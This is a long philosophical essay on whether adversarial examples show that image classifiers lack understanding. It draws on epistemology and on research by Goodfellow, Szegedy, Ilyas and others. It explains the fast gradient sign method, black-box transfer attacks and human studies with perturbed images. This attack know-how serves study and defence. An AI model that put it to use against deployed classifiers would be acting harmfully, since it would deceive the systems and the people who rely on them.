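Handfield and Bird argue that an object cannot have a disposition together with a mask that is part of the object itself. In one of their examples, a man who cannot digest lactose adds the missing enzyme to his milk and feels fine, but he is still lactose intolerant. Nobody says that a man whose body makes the enzyme is also lactose intolerant, with a built-in mask. By the same reasoning, they conclude that the man who forgets to carry has no straightforward disposition to add correctly. The philosopher Michael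 Fara disagrees, and thinks some objects can have both a disposition and an internal mask.

If Handfield and Bird are right, "something interfered" is a poor excuse when the fault is internal. But the man may still understand addition. Everyone is liable to such lapses, so nobody has the unqualified disposition, and understanding addition must consist in something else.

The noise that an error-finder adds comes from outside the network, but it is part of the picture the network has to classify, and the network's own weights make it sensitive to the noise. A person shown the same picture sees a panda. On Handfield and Bird's view, then, the network lacks the disposition to label every recognisable panda correctly, rather than having one that the noise masks. It may well have a narrower disposition that covers ordinary photographs.

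Ernest Sosa gives a more detailed scheme in *Judgment and Agency* (2015), dividing a complete competence into *seat*, *shape* and *situation*. In driving, the seat is the basic skill, which a driver keeps even while asleep. The right shape includes being awake and sober, and the right situation includes a road that isn't covered in ice. If she skids on ice, that doesn't show that she never learned to drive.

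An image classifier with fixed weights does not get tired or drunk, so its temporary condition can excuse very little. Its defenders have to argue that an adversarial example is a bad condition to work in, like an icy road for a driver. Whether that excuse works depends on the system's purpose. Ice is a good excuse for a driver in Cairo but a bad one for someone hired to deliver parcels in northern Norway. Similarly, a system that fails only when someone searches for failures may be competent enough to sort a photo album but not to do a job where people will attack it. This is a sensible way to decide where to use the system, but it doesn't settle what the system has learned, which is the same in both jobs.

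### Barns that are only fronts

Alvin Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) presents a well-known example that he credits to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn and correctly believes that it is a barn. But the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road, and any of them would have convinced him equally. Goldman concluded that Henry does not *know* that it is a barn. Sosa grants Henry a basic kind of knowledge, because his true belief comes from a real competence, but denies him a higher kind that requires a correct view of his own reliability.

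The façades are adversarial examples for people. Someone built them to look like barns, and anyone who walks behind them can see they are not. But nobody thinks Henry lacks the concept of a barn. Premise 2 of the original inference, that anyone who understood the task would not fail on this input, is plainly false here.

Henry, however, has a good excuse, because he cannot see the back of the building from the road. His excuse passes the test for excuses, since he gets the right answer if he gets out and walks round the building. This excuse does not apply to the network, because the altered picture still contains everything a person needs to recognise the panda.

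Goldman's case also helps with the worry that a network's errors lie so close to its correct answers. The façades matter because Henry could easily have come across one. On the two spheres, the errors were close to correctly classified points but very unlikely to come up. Someone who follows Goldman should care mainly about that probability, and should say that the classifier's right answers are safe in ordinary use. When an error-finder chooses the inputs, errors become likely, as façades are in Henry's district. Even the right answers may then fall short of knowledge, although the classifier is the same.

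A failure found by search can be evidence against knowledge in one setting without being evidence against ability in general. People who argue about adversarial examples often treat evidence against one as evidence against the other.

### When a model can do something

Philosophers developed these ideas for people and ordinary objects. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt them to learned models, mainly language models. Their example is an imaginary man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct answer isn't enough to show that he can, because he may have been lucky. A failure in a badly lit room does not show that he lacks the ability. Even a long run of correct answers may mislead, since Kevin might remember the labels of these particular vases, or might be sorting them by condition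 in a collection where the forgeries happen to be more battered.

Their proposal is that a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Background conditions include the wording of the request and the method for choosing each word of the answer. "Trying" means only that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. They suggest a test for this:

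1. The output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task.
2. The output stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that does not matter.

A model that is adding 23 and 34 should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "What is 23 + 34?" is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If a user says "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's answer of 57 is correct, but it would still be 57 if 23 became 24, so it is no evidence that the model can add. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this test and counts the successes among the rest. If the model succeeds reliably in even one set of conditions, it has the capability.

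The bookkeeper can add, even though she gets some long sums wrong. Her answer changes if someone alters the last digit of the sum but not if someone rewords the question, so her wrong answers are real attempts at addition. She gets the sums right when she has paper, and succeeding under one good set of conditions is enough to show that she has the ability.

Removing the noise from the panda picture changes the network's answer from "gibbon" to "panda", even though the noise makes no difference to which animal is shown. The answer "gibbon" therefore fails the second part of the test, and the evaluator discards it as a non-attempt instead of marking it as a failure. But the correct answer on the original photograph fails for the same reason, because adding the noise changes it. Since a search can find such noise for almost any picture, an evaluator who allowed it in the test would discard almost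 every answer. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of inputs, and here the network would count as trying on almost none.

Harding and Sharadin avoid this outcome by considering only changes that the model could encounter where it will be used. If nobody will add calculated noise to the pictures, the network's answer on the original panda counts as a successful attempt, and the network can label photographs in that setting. The same network lacks that ability in a setting where attackers would add the noise. They accept that ability depends on the setting in this way. In their example, an auctioneer could usefully employ Kevin to check vases that Kevin has seen before, even if he has no general ability to detect forgeries.

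Their account answers well what a model can do in a given job, but it is less helpful in explaining why the model succeeds. They accept that explaining an output may require looking inside the model.

### Understanding as a grasp of reasons

Some philosophers think that understanding requires more than reliable success. Alison Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that someone who understands why something is so can explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same when the reasons are somewhat different. Stephen Grimm holds in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* (2014) that understanding involves grasping how one thing depends on another, and so being able to anticipate how a change in one would affect the other.

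A bookkeeper correctly adds 4,600,000 and 2,399,999 to get 6,999,999. When the smaller number goes up by one, she forgets to carry and gets 6,000,000. Someone who understands how a sum depends on its parts knows that raising one part cannot lower the total. If she compares the two answers and says that one must be wrong, she has this understanding but failed to use it. If she sees nothing odd, she has a real gap in her understanding that thousands of correct sums had hidden.

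One failure can therefore outweigh many successes. Suppose that all the forgeries in a collection are battered and all the real Ming vases are in fine condition. If Kevin sorts a thousand of them correctly, that result is equally probable whether he judges by condition or knows about glazes, so it doesn't favour either explanation. The evaluator then shows him one forgery in perfect condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert would call it genuine 2 per cent of the time and someone who judged by condition would do so 90 per cent of the time. If Kevin calls it genuine, the likelihood ratio is 45, and an observer who began at even odds should be about 98 per cent sure that he judges by condition.

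The evaluator chose this vase because the two hypotheses predict different answers from Kevin, and she chose it before she knew what he would say. If she had shown him 500 perfect forgeries and reported only one that he got wrong, that error would be nearly worthless as evidence, like the error found among 460 variations of a question. The counter-argument about determined searches is much weaker against an input that someone designed to separate two explanations and tried once than against inputs that someone picked because the system failed on them.

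A single failure can also mean very little. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which is about using test results to choose training data, treats one failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The wording may have been ambiguous, the model's output may vary between runs, or the marking software may have misread the answer. The paper proposes grouping similar test items and looking for a stable pattern. Kevin's perfect forgery was informative because the evaluator had a specific rival explanation in mind, but she would still do well to try a few more.

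Catherine Elgin gives a different reason for caution in *True Enough* (2017). She argues that people understand a subject through a body of connected ideas, which may include useful falsehoods such as the physicist's ideal gas. Such understanding comes in degrees. On her view, a wrong answer shows a weakness somewhere in that body of ideas, but it may take many more wrong answers to show that the ideas as a whole are incoherent.

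### Questions to ask about a failure

These accounts disagree about what ability, knowledge and understanding are, but they make the same facts about a failure important.

1. How hard was the search? An evaluator should report how many inputs she tried, whether she chose this one before or after seeing the answer, and what she could see inside the system. Random seven-digit sums expose the bookkeeper after about two tries.

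2. What caused the failure? A proposed cause should predict other failures. If a dropped carry explains the bookkeeper's answer, then every sum with that carry should come out a million too low, and the rest should be right. If she misread a digit, her other answers should show no such pattern.

3. Does removing a limit restore success? Paper and extra time leave the bookkeeper's knowledge as it was, whereas a course in arithmetic might not. Retraining a network is more like the course. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new model, although they allow that success after very little retraining is indirect evidence that the old one already had the ability.

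4. Can the system correct itself? A person who checks her sum and finds the missing carry shows that she holds herself to the rule for addition. Kripke warned against relying on correction by other people, because a suggestible person will also give up a right answer when someone objects to it. An evaluator should therefore challenge right answers as well as wrong ones, and give credit only if the system abandons the wrong ones and keeps the others.

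## Photographs altered by invisible noise

The search that changed the network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon" took a single calculation, using a method also used in training. A training program calculates the *loss*, $J(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly a network's answer fits the correct label. Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is the picture and $y$ is the label. The program then calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

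Goodfellow and colleagues reversed this procedure. They left the weights alone and calculated how the loss changes with each pixel. Their *fast gradient sign method* then moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so each pixel value goes up or down by $\epsilon$. For the panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it isn't rational for a classifier to respond to differences finer than the precision of its images.

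An earlier method from Szegedy and colleagues was slower but could produce a specific wrong label, by searching for the smallest change to the image that would cause it. They used it to make one network label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich", including one of a school bus, according to Communications of the ACM.

### Ten thousand changes of one hundredth

Tiny changes to a photograph's pixels can have a large effect because a network adds up many numbers. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results to get a score.

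Suppose that a picture has 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, that every weight is either +1 or −1, and that the classifier answers "panda" if the score is above zero. A certain photograph scores 40. Changing one value by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.01, and even turning a black pixel white moves it by only 1. But an error-finder who knows the weights can lower every value that has a weight of +1 and raise every value that has a weight of −1. Each change then reduces the score by 0.01, and together they reduce it by

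$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$$

The score falls from 40 to −60, although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range. If the error-finder had chosen the direction of each change at random, their effects would mostly have cancelled out. The score would typically have moved by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, and the answer would still have been "panda".

If each of $n$ inputs can change by at most $\epsilon$ and the weights have an average size of $m$, the weighted sum can shift by at most $\epsilon m n$. This maximum grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even when $\epsilon$ stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6 per cent. When they moved each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99 per cent. People can see a change of that size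 but can still read the digits easily.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are too linear to resist this kind of attack. Their method supports this conclusion, since it treats the network as if it were linear near each picture and still fools it most of the time.

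This arithmetic explains how a small perturbation can change a score a lot, but not why a network has weights that make this particular pattern of specks count as evidence for a gibbon. One possibility is that the weights reflect accidents of the training pictures, as when a pupil who has seen only three French people, all tall, concludes that the French are tall. Statisticians call this *overfitting*.

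### The same picture fools other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested this possibility by dividing 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different designs on one half and a third network on the other. They altered a separate set of digits until the first network got all of them wrong, then showed the altered digits to the other two networks.

| Perturbation built for the first network | Errors by a different design, same half | Errors by the same design, other half |
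|---|---|---|
| Smallest that fools the first network | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same directions, enlarged to a spread of 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise with a spread of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations caused few errors in the network trained on different pictures. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations, that network made about 16 times as many errors as it did with random noise of the same size. In the four comparisons between networks trained on different halves of the training data, the enlarged perturbations caused error rates of 22 to 50 per cent.

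The third network never saw that training set, so accidents of the set can't explain this. Different models also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then showed them to a simple linear classifier. When both models got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. Each digit has nine possible wrong labels, so unrelated mistakes would agree far less often.

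The networks in these experiments learned from different examples but by very similar methods, so their shared errors might come from a pattern in the pictures or from a weakness in the method. Two bookkeepers who learned from the same bad textbook may well make the same mistake. This second possibility weakens the argument in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that adversarial examples are unlikely to be ordinary bugs because separately written programs would hardly have the same one.

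Transfer between networks also weakens the excuse that the attacker could see inside the network being attacked. Noise computed from another network's weights still caused a 43 per cent error rate in the third network. An attack like this needs only a similar network and examples of the same kind.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the perturbations contain real evidence for the label the classifier assigns. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see. If gibbon photographs have a faint pattern that panda photographs lack, a network will learn to use it, and someone searching for errors can add the same pattern to a panda photograph.

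They define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is zero. Suppose that there are only two classes, and that the label $y$ is +1 for one and −1 for the other. A useful but non-robust feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

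where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over natural pictures and $\delta$ is any permitted perturbation. On natural pictures, the feature tends to point to the right label. Under the worst small perturbation, it tends to point to the wrong one.

To find out whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. They took a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Say it showed a dog.
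2. They picked a target class at random, say "cat".
3. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat". To a person, it still showed a dog.
4. They put the altered picture in the new training set with the label "cat".

After doing this for the whole collection, they trained a new network from scratch on the result and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

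The new network scored 63.3 per cent on ordinary photographs, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network with normal training. If the perturbations had been meaningless, the new network could have learned only to connect specks with the word "cat". Ordinary photographs of cats don't contain those specks, so it should have scored about 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. On a collection of larger photographs, the new network scored 87.9 per cent and the normally trained one scored 96.6 per cent.

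In a second version, the target label followed a fixed rule, so that, for example, every picture of a dog was labelled "cat". A network that relied on what people can see would have learned to call ordinary dogs "cat" and got almost everything wrong. The new network nevertheless labelled 43.7 per cent of the small pictures and 64.4 per cent of the larger ones correctly.

So the perturbation that made a network classify a dog as a cat contained something that also helps networks recognise cats in ordinary photographs. Ilyas, quoted in Communications of the ACM, suggests imagining a very faint pattern that indicates the true class, which small changes can hide or replace with a pattern from another class. According to the same article, when Haohan Wang and colleagues filtered the finest detail out of pictures, the networks they tested did worse, which fits this account.

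It also explains transfer, where adversarial examples made for one network fool another. Two networks trained on different photographs of gibbons will learn the same faint pattern if gibbon photographs tend to have it. Ilyas and colleagues used one network to build a set of mislabelled pictures, then trained networks of five designs on them. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples from the original network.

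### The objections in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* published a set of critical responses in August 2019, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced them. Several of the critics ran new experiments.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered dogs contained faint traces of robust cat features, and that the new network had learned from those. He found that these could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the network's 88 per cent accuracy when the targets were random. This is a substantial correction, but such traces don't so easily explain the result with fixed targets. There, the robust features of every picture pointed mainly to the wrong class, so a network that relied on them should have done worse than chance.

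*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also identifies a problem with the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. A feature can be the sum of a robust feature, such as a measure of floppy ears, and a meaningless measurement that an attacker can easily change. This sum predicts the label on natural pictures but fails under attack, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though only its robust part is useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such combinations, but reply that if networks relied only on features of this kind, the new network would have learned nothing from the mislabelled pictures.

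Another contributor, Eric Wallace, pointed out that the first network had learned from correct labels, so the second was learning from it indirectly, through its mistakes. That is true, but the second network could get the first's information about cats only through the perturbations and the labels attached to them, so the perturbations must still have contained something useful about cats.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provides the most important counterexample, a way to construct adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. These perturbations exploit a quirk of one network and contain no useful evidence about the target class.

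Nakkiran's result shows that some adversarial examples don't come from useful features. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they acknowledge his counterexample. What an altered picture shows about a network therefore depends on whether the network's mistake comes from useful features. A good first test is whether other networks make the same mistake, though a shared weakness in the learning method would also produce that result.

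### Green, grue and lens flare

A pattern can predict labels well without being a real property of pandas or gibbons. Buckner compares this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, which seems to be good evidence that all emeralds are green. But if "grue" means green before some future date and blue after it, every emerald examined so far is also grue, and nobody takes this as evidence that emeralds will look blue after that date.

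Explaining why "green" is a better word than "grue" is surprisingly hard. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" could define "green" as grue before that date and bleen after it. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because we have always used words like it. W. V. Quine's answer was more reassuring: evolution shaped our senses to pick out similarities that helped our ancestors survive.

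Buckner points out that Quine's answer justifies starting with the features people notice, but not using only those. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually give up our inborn sense of similarity. A network doesn't start with that sense, so it may find regularities we would never have looked for. If they predict well, the fact that people can't see them is a poor reason to call them false.

The comparison with "grue" is helpful but imperfect. All the evidence so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well, and their predictions will differ only in the future. Non-robust features have already been tested on new cases, and they predict the labels of natural photographs outside the network's training set. They indicate a different label from the visible features when someone alters a picture to separate the two.

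Even so, a feature that predicts well may be an artefact like lens flare instead of a real pattern. Buckner's other example of an artefact is the *Gibbs phenomenon*, which appears when engineers add smooth waves together to approximate a signal that has a sudden jump. The result overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but gives the wrong height for the signal there. Someone has to know what causes the overshoot to use it without misreading it.

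The mislabelled pictures show that the features are useful, but not whether they are in the photographs or are artefacts produced by the networks, since artefacts can be useful too. Transfer between networks is some evidence that the features are in the photographs. But similar networks might produce similar artefacts, just as cameras with similar lenses produce similar flare. Agreement between systems that learn in very different ways would be better evidence.

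Whether the faint gibbon pattern is a real property of gibbons or an artefact matters less for the question of understanding than it does for science. In either case, a network that uses the pattern is responding to something other than what people mean by "gibbon".

### Knowing which sign should win

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, accepts that networks learn reliable features that people don't use, but he is less willing to excuse the networks' mistakes. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could use their shape, which partly defines what they are; pleats and laces, which people also use to tell them apart; a fine texture typical of sweaters, which people ignore; or a background that happens to be common in the image collection. He thinks networks use all of these.

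He complains that models often learn neither how important each feature is nor what causal role it plays. Even if a classifier strongly associates some texture on a panda with gibbons, the animal's shape should outweigh it, because pandas and gibbons have very different shapes. In his lending example of a causal mistake, people with more pets might be more likely to repay their loans, but buying another pet doesn't make anyone more creditworthy. In one attack he cites, buying a bird could make an applicant eligible for a loan.

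The altered panda involves a similar confusion. An animal's fur produces a pattern in a photograph, so the pattern is a sign of the animal. But adding the pattern to an image file doesn't change which animal was photographed.

A defender of the network can reply that its training never taught it whether to rely on shape or faint texture when the two disagree. In natural photographs of pandas they nearly always agree, so a network gains little by learning this. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Freiesleben himself notes that a network learns a single distribution of pictures and labels, from which it can't work out what would happen if someone intervened.

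This reply explains the gap but does not remove it. Kevin, who judged Ming vases by their condition, could also say that every forgery he had seen was battered. That would be a fair excuse, but he still would not know how to recognise a forgery. The altered panda is like the forgery in perfect condition. Two cues disagree, so the network's answer shows which one it follows.

The evaluator chose Kevin's vase before she knew his answer, whereas a gradient search selects a perturbation for its effect. This difference matters less here than in the example of the 460 variations, because Szegedy and colleagues chose at random which photographs to display, discarded none, and could fool the network on every picture they tried. A person who gave priority to shape would not fail so consistently on changes that didn't affect shape.

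Freiesleben also cites evidence in the networks' favour. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one set of pictures to a different task with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to that set. Tests of one network's internal activity suggest that it uses colours such as red to recognise fire engines. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

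### Training against the worst case

If ordinary training gives a network no reason to prefer robust features, a different kind of training might. Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that do best against the most damaging perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of permitted perturbations. This is a *minimax* problem, because the weights are chosen to minimise the same quantity that the perturbations are chosen to maximise. In practice, the training program alternates between searching for a perturbation that makes the current network fail and adjusting the weights so that the network gets the altered picture right.

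In adversarial training, a faint pattern that an attacker can reverse is useless to the network, so it has to rely on something else. Training on random noise doesn't have the same effect, because the noise rarely pushes in a harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network given ordinary training misclassified 89.4 per cent of adversarially altered digits. Training on random noise left the error rate at about 86 or 90 per cent, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9 per cent and made the weights easier for people to interpret. But when the adversarially trained network did make a mistake, its average confidence was 81.4 per cent.

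That result is from 2014 and comes from a one-step attack on images of handwritten digits. Attacks that take many steps usually succeed more often, so the result is weak evidence of how robust the best image classifiers are now.

Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered pictures of the digits, but it often lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that adversarial training forces a network to ignore information that would help it classify. He said the lower accuracy may be a more realistic measure of how well networks recognise things the way people do. If he is right, part of a network's ordinary test score comes from evidence that people don't use, so the score overstates how well the network has learned our concepts.

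Ilyas and colleagues also showed that the effect of the features can be separated from the effect of the training method. For each picture in the collection, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced the same response in the last layer of an adversarially trained network as the original picture did. This kept the features that the network used and made the others uninformative. A new network trained on the adjusted images in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust. When they made the images with an ordinarily trained network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

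Ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network if the non-robust features in the training data no longer help. This counts against the view that networks can learn only brittle features. Training on such data also makes the comparison with people fairer, since people don't learn from pixel patterns too faint to see.

A robust network doesn't necessarily have the human concept either. Adversarial training protects mainly against the perturbations in $\Delta$, which the engineers choose, and a classifier that has learned to ignore small changes may also ignore changes that matter. In work described in Communications of the ACM, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues found that completely different images can lead a network to the same prediction, and that adversarially trained networks seem more prone to this.

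### Too many features in too little space

Gorton and Lewis favour a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network's features share units. Sharing works well when only a few features are active at once, because each then produces slight false signals in the others, which the network can learn to suppress. An attacker can defeat this by slightly activating many features that overlap with "gibbon". The false signals then add up, like the 10,000 changes of one hundredth.

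They tested the idea on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature appeared less often, the networks stored more features and generally became easier to fool. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features, with less overlap between them.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier. Gorton and Lewis used a second network to break the internal activity of one classifier, ResNet18, into separate features. The method worked better on adversarially trained versions, which suggests that their features overlapped less. In the last stage of the ordinary classifier, a many-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

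This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Gorton and Lewis showed in toy networks that changing superposition changes robustness. In the real classifier, they could show only that making a network more robust appears to reduce superposition. They acknowledge that other causes may also contribute. Some of their toy networks were more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the amount of superposition can't fully explain robustness.

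Their account doesn't necessarily contradict that of Ilyas and colleagues. They suggest that a network can learn from mislabelled pictures because the perturbations contain mixtures of signals that are useful in their own right, but their experiments don't test this. If the suggestion is correct, the 63.3 per cent accuracy is about equally probable on both accounts, so it isn't a reason to prefer either.

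The choice would affect how much the panda mistake counts against the network. If the mistake is a lapse in performance, superposition suggests that the network is short of space to store features separately. The network could then have a good gibbon feature that activates by mistake because other features crowd it. But Gorton and Lewis have no way to reduce the crowding in a real network without changing what it has learned. Adversarial training can't test this explanation, because it also teaches the network new things.

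### What kind of understanding is missing

If understanding means reliable success on natural inputs, the altered photographs are hardly evidence against it. A network that scores 95.3 per cent on new pictures still does so after someone finds altered ones that fool it, and the mislabelled training set helps to explain why it scores so well. The Potemkin remark that this success is fake is therefore too strong, at least where the network relies on features that predict the label.

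Photographs altered by invisible noise are strong evidence that an ordinary network doesn't have the same concepts as people. Changes that people consider irrelevant can alter its answer on nearly every picture, and finding them doesn't require a long search or, for many pictures, access to the network. This would be very surprising if the network classified pandas by the features people use. The main reason for caution is superposition, which might make a human-like concept misfire. Even then, the network's answers wouldn't reliably follow that concept.

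It is harder to say whether the network succeeds for the right reasons. Imagine a birdwatcher who identifies birds by faint calls that nobody else can hear, and so has good reasons for her answers. Then someone hides a loudspeaker behind a robin and plays the call of a wren. If she says "wren" with the robin in full view, she has failed to grasp that a call is only a sign of a bird, and that a clear view should count for more. An ordinary network makes the same mistake when faint noise changes its answer about a clear photograph of a panda. Perturbations like Nakkiran's also change the network's answer, even though they contain no real features of the wrong class, as if the loudspeaker played only static.

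## People shown altered images

The case against the network relies on a comparison with people, who still see a panda after the change. A defender of the network can turn the comparison round with a *parity argument*:

1. Suppose that failing on an input found by search proves a lack of understanding.
2. People also fail on inputs found by search.
3. Then people do not understand what they see.
4. But they do, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

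For the parity argument to answer the panda case, people must fail on pictures that are changed only slightly and still show everything a viewer needs. A barn façade would fool Henry, which makes step 2 easy to defend if every kind of trick counts, but the façade hides what he would need to see.

### A sixteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs of cats, dogs, spiders, snakes, broccoli and cabbages. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns to interrupt the brain's processing of it. The viewer had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

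The researchers looked for changes that fooled ten networks at once, hoping that these would also fool people, because they could not run the search on the viewers themselves. They put a model of the eye in front of each network to blur the outer parts of the picture, as human eyes do, so that the search could not rely on detail that people can't see. A pixel value could change by up to 32 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is enough for viewers to notice.

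The researchers counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label of the original photograph. They used that label because people with unlimited time still generally gave it to the altered version. By this standard, a hurried viewer who calls an altered photograph of a cat "dog" is wrong.

Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested people on photographs with the perturbation turned upside down. This kept the amount of noise the same, but the perturbation no longer lined up with the picture. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered photographs than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the upside-down controls. In another test, both available labels were wrong. For example, a viewer might see an aeroplane with a perturbation aimed at "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People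 chose the targeted label more often than chance in all three groups of pictures.

The effect is real but small. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people's accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent. The perturbations succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time against two networks that had not been used in the search, although one of them had been adversarially trained.

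The hurried viewers also have a good excuse, because they had limited time to look and most people get the right answer without that limit.

### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels out of 255. Their work is the basis of Google DeepMind's report that adversarial images subtly affect people.

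In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. One version of an omelette photograph, for example, might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Viewers sometimes had to pick the picture that looked more like a cat and sometimes the one that looked more like a truck. Because the same pair came with both questions, nobody could do well by always picking the noisier picture.

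With changes of only 2 levels, people picked the version that the search had aimed at on 52 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50. A network that had played no part in the search did so on 85.3 per cent. One way to read these figures is to suppose that the perturbation decides the answer on a share $q$ of trials and that the viewer guesses on the rest. Then

$$q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = 0.52$$

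so $q$ is 4 per cent for people. The same calculation gives about 71 per cent for the network.

People learn to see in a very different way from networks, yet the altered images still shift their answers slightly in the same direction. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This gives some support to the view that non-robust features are in the photographs rather than artefacts of the networks.

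The experiment is poor support for step 2 of the parity argument, because nobody in it made a mistake. A person who picks the more cat-like of two omelettes still knows she is looking at omelettes. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. With changes of 32 levels and no time limit, people confused cats and dogs 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for the control pictures. The researchers accept that the noise may simply have covered important parts of the animal.

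### Changing nine answers in ten

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a much larger effect when they used adversarially trained networks to find the image changes. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, they showed 119 people pictures of animals for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose one of nine labels, such as "dog", "crab" or "insect".

Gaziv and colleagues limited the total size of a perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the size is

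$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th of 150,528 values. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart on this measure. Random noise of size 30 or less hardly affects what people see.

Perturbations of size 30 made using an adversarially trained network changed about 90 per cent of people's answers. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Perturbations of the same size made using an ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in a real photograph of the target animal had almost none either. The results were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

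This is the best evidence for step 2, but it is harder to say that the viewers were wrong. A perturbation of size 30 could turn 300 pixels from black to white, enough to draw a line across a picture 224 pixels wide. Random noise of that size does little because it doesn't form a shape. If the perturbation in effect adds a cat's face to a dog, "cat" may be a fair description of the result. Gaziv and colleagues count it as an error because it differs from the label of the original photograph. Elsayed and colleagues had foreseen this problem, writing that anyone who tried to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than human labels.

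### Images that defeat the best robust network

The same problem arises in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The researchers attacked 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, and their best network, a very robust classifier, misclassified 2,629 of them. People's accuracy on those 2,629 was 25 per cent lower than on the clean versions, and every participant's accuracy fell by at least 21 per cent.

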